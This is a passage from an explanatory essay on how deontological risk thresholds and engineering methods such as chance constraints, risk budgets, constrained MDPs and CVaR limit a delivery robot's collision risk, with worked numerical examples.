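| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 100 trips a day completes a million trips in ten days.

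Real trips aren't fully independent, since all the robots may run the same software. In an extreme case, the only danger is a software fault that has a one-in-a-million chance of existing and would make every trip end in a collision. The chance of at least one collision in a million trips is then only one in a million, but if the fault exists, there are a million collisions. The average is still one collision per million trips, the same as when trips are independent.

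### Whose risk, and over how many acts?

Applying the threshold to the whole sequence of acts would remove the inconsistency. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any large system of criminal justice. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was below a thousandth of the threshold, the combined risk over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed it. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If only a juror's own past verdicts count, one jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt and another 99% sure, because the second had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent.

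By the same logic, whether a robot may enter a corridor would depend on how many trips it, or the whole fleet, had already made. A fleet operator can reasonably keep a running total of risk, although this seems an odd way to judge a defendant.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold differently, arguing that it doesn't lead to these dilemmas if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. If the robots make a million trips past a million different people, somebody will probably get hit, but each person faces a risk of only one in a million. A colleague who meets a robot 20 times a day, 250 days a year, has a stronger objection, because after ten years and 50,000 encounters her chance of having been hit is about 5%.

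Limiting only each person's risk can also have terrible results, as Huemer shows with a soldier who can end a war in several ways. If the limit is 10%, the soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. But he may have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each resident's risk is only 10%. A robot designer who limits the risk to each person therefore also needs to limit the total harm.

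Another objection is that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. Tarsney asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be fine and a 28% chance forbidden, and Jackson and Smith (2016) raise the same objection in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*. Tarsney's answer uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. He assumes that keeping a duty is better than any ordinary benefit and that breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. In the simplest cases, the cautious option then dominates the risky one exactly when the chance of a violation is at least 50%.

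A robot that followed only this principle could accept a 49% chance of a collision. Tarsney finds a 49% risk implausibly high for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person. He presents the result as a minimum that leaves room for stricter rules.

To avoid the problem with the skiers, he assesses each choice separately. This doesn't work well for a robot, which may choose a new command ten times a second. If the limit is a risk of one in a million per choice, the 36,000 choices in an hour can add up to a risk of 3.6%. With a processor that chooses 100 times a second, the same limit would permit up to 36%, even though the robot's task and surroundings hadn't changed.

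### Giving the rule a finite weight

Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority. If the certainty of breaking a rule has a finite weight W against an act, a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. Suppose a collision is as bad as losing ten million parcels. The extra risk of 10⁻¹⁰ per trip is then as bad as losing a thousandth of a parcel, so the robot sets off. But as with the weighted score for the epoxy floor, delivering enough parcels could justify a collision that is certain to happen.

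Lee-Stronach describes a compromise in which the value of doing good can grow only up to a limit. For example, let a collision cost 1 and let n parcels be worth

0.0001 × n / (n + 99)

One parcel is worth 0.000001, so it can justify an extra risk of up to one in a million. The parcels' total value stays below 0.0001 however many there are, so the robot never accepts an extra risk of one in 10,000 or more. Below that threshold, it trades risk against progress. The drawback is that the hundredth parcel is worth only about a quarter as much as the first. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that it is hard to explain why helping one person should count for less because others have also benefited.

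Another option is to ignore very small risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and notes that it lets absolutist theories give enough guidance under risk. If the designer rounds every risk below 10⁻⁸ down to zero, the trip and the wait count as equally safe, and the robot chooses the trip because it delivers the parcel. The designer must still keep track of the total risk, because a billion risks of 10⁻⁹ are not negligible together.

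### How engineers limit risk

Engineers usually replace "never" with a limit on probability. Let R be the reward for progress, such as the number of parcels delivered. A planner with a chance constraint solves

maximise E[R] subject to P(σ violates φ_safe) ≤ ε

where E is the expected value and ε is the limit. Suppose that a robot's stopping position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of touching a wall, it must aim to stop 15 centimetres away. One in a million requires 24 centimetres, and one in a billion requires 30. No margin gives a probability of zero, because a normal distribution has no largest error.

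The planner does not take into account differences in risk between plans that are below the limit. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it chooses a plan that delivers four parcels at a risk of 9 × 10⁻⁷ over one that delivers three at a risk of 10⁻⁹, even though the first plan is 900 times as risky.

The limit can apply to each moment or to the whole run. Tumova and colleagues mention a risk-based version of STL that places risk constraints on the basic statements about the robot's state. If D is the distance to the nearest person, the two possibilities are

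G (P(D > 0) ≥ 1 − ε)

P(G (D > 0)) ≥ 1 − ε

The upper formula limits the risk at each moment, so the total risk can grow with the length of the run, while the lower one limits the risk of the whole run.

A risk budget divides a limit for a whole mission among its parts. If trip k has a collision risk of εₖ, then

P(at least one collision) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

This holds whether or not the trips are independent, so a planner that keeps the sum below ε also keeps the mission's risk below ε. With a budget of one in 10,000 for 100 trips, it could allow each trip a risk of one in a million. If 90 of the trips go through quiet corridors and need only a tenth of that, each of the other ten can have 9.1 in a million. The planner must not reset the budget after every safe trip, or the sum no longer has a limit. Somebody also has to decide what the robot does when the budget runs out, since waiting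 carries risk too.

### Averages and worst cases

A constrained Markov decision process limits an expected total instead of a probability. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a robot by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state and a reward rₜ for each step. The constrained version adds a cost cₜ, for instance 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise, and looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

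maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Many versions also give later steps less weight. Unlike a chance constraint, this approach counts a second collision in the same run in addition to the first.

Because the limit applies to an average, the best policy may be to choose at random. Suppose the limit, d, is one in a million, and the robot can deliver one parcel by a route with no risk or two parcels by a route with a risk of two in a million. The best policy is to toss a coin to pick the route. On average, the robot delivers 1.5 parcels per trip and exactly meets the limit, but on half its trips the people it passes face twice the permitted risk.

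None of these limits distinguishes a light touch from a serious crash unless the designer measures severity. Tumova, in *Formal methods for robot planning*, defines risk as E[L], where L is the severity of a violation. But a small chance of a crash can have the same expected severity as a larger chance of a bump. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks at the worst outcomes instead. At level α, it is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases, which equals

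CVaR_α(L) = min over z of (z + E[max(L − z, 0)] / (1 − α))

The following two routes have the same expected severity.

| | Chance of contact | Severity of contact | E[L] | CVaR at α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded corridor | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Steep ramp | 0.01% | 100 | 0.01 | 10 |

In the worst 0.1% of trips on each route, every corridor trip ends in a bump and a tenth of the ramp trips end in a crash, which gives the ramp an average of 10. A limit of 5 on CVaR therefore rules out the ramp, whereas a chance constraint with ε = 0.1% rules out the corridor. The CVaR comparison also depends on the level α, since both routes have a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.99.

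Any of these measures can serve as a limit or as part of the score that the planner maximises.

| Method | Does safety have priority over progress? |
|---|---|
| Strict lexicographic ordering over p | Yes, and the goal decides only exact ties |
| Chance constraint or risk budget | Yes above the limit, but not below it |
| Constrained Markov decision process | Yes above the limit, which applies to the average over runs |
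| Limit on CVaR | Yes above the limit, which applies to the average of the worst outcomes |
| Maximise E[R] − λ × risk, with any measure of risk | No, λ is an exchange rate |

A limit on risk still implies an exchange rate between collisions and deliveries. Suppose that raising the limit on the daily chance of a collision from one in a million to two in a million would let the robot deliver one more parcel a day. A designer who refuses is treating a collision as worse than the loss of a million parcels. But the designer makes this trade once, before the robot sets off, and the robot can't change it when it is running late.

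### What "hard" means, and who sets the limit

A hard requirement in a planner is hard only within the planner's model. The robot may stay within its limit according to the model and still be dangerous because the model is wrong, a difficulty that Tumova calls the "no-good-model challenge". If the planner keeps the risk below ε whenever its model is right, then

P(collision) ≤ ε + P(the model is wrong)

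Suppose the model is wrong on one trip in 100,000, for instance because the sensors miss a person in dark clothing. Tightening ε from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the bound only from 11 to about 10 in a million, so a better sensor would help much more than a stricter planner.

Unless a law or standard prescribes a limit, the manufacturer chooses ε, possibly by leaving the software's default in place. The people in the corridor, who bear the risk, may have no say. Public authorities set limits for some other hazards. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an annual risk of death of one in 10,000 as roughly the most a member of the public should have to bear, and regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This approach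 combines a ceiling, a trade-off that favours safety, and a level below which regulators usually ask for nothing further.

For the colleague who meets the robot 5,000 times a year, the ceiling is a fatal risk of two in 100 million per encounter, and the lower level is two in ten billion. These numbers are somewhat arbitrary. That is a problem for a moral theory that claims to describe a real boundary between right and wrong, but less of one for a regulation, which can set a number by convention and change it later.

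### The case for a strict rule anyway

Testing alone can't show whether a trip has a collision risk of 1.0 or 0.9 in a billion. Even to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a billion, a company would need about three billion trips without a collision, which would take a fleet of 1,000 robots 82 years at 100 trips per robot per day. A strict lexicographic ordering over probabilities can depend on differences too small to measure, so unreliable estimates don't support it. Such estimates are enough to support a fixed rule about something the robot can observe, such as "never drive into an occupied doorway".

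Estimates can also err in favour of the goal, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 routes, each with a true risk of two in a million, and the limit is one in a million. For 1% of the routes, it estimates at most half the true risk. Those ten routes pass, and whichever one the planner chooses exceeds the limit. Searching more routes makes it more likely that at least one passes by mistake. Predictions about people can have the same effect, as when the Cruise car sped up towards the crossing pedestrian.

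A fixed rule is also easier to audit. An inspector can check the recordings of a single run to see whether the robot drove into an occupied doorway, preferably using a camera that the robot doesn't rely on. A claim that the risk was below one in a million concerns all the runs that might have happened. No single trace can violate it, so it has no bad prefix and isn't a safety property in the formal sense. To test it, an inspector needs statistics from many trips. If the true risk is one in a million, there is still a 9.5% chance of at least one collision in the first 100,000 trips, so one collision is only weak evidence against the claim. The chance of two or more is only 0.5%, so a second collision would be strong evidence, but the inspector would get it only after the robots had hit someone twice.

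Designers can use probabilities to choose a rule that the robot then follows without weighing probabilities itself. For example, they can use the stopping errors to derive the rule "stay at least 24 centimetres from any wall", which the robot must follow however urgent the parcel is. The rule will sometimes be too cautious. If it applies on both sides, a robot 50 centimetres wide can't use a doorway narrower than 98 centimetres, even at a speed where touching the frame would do no damage.
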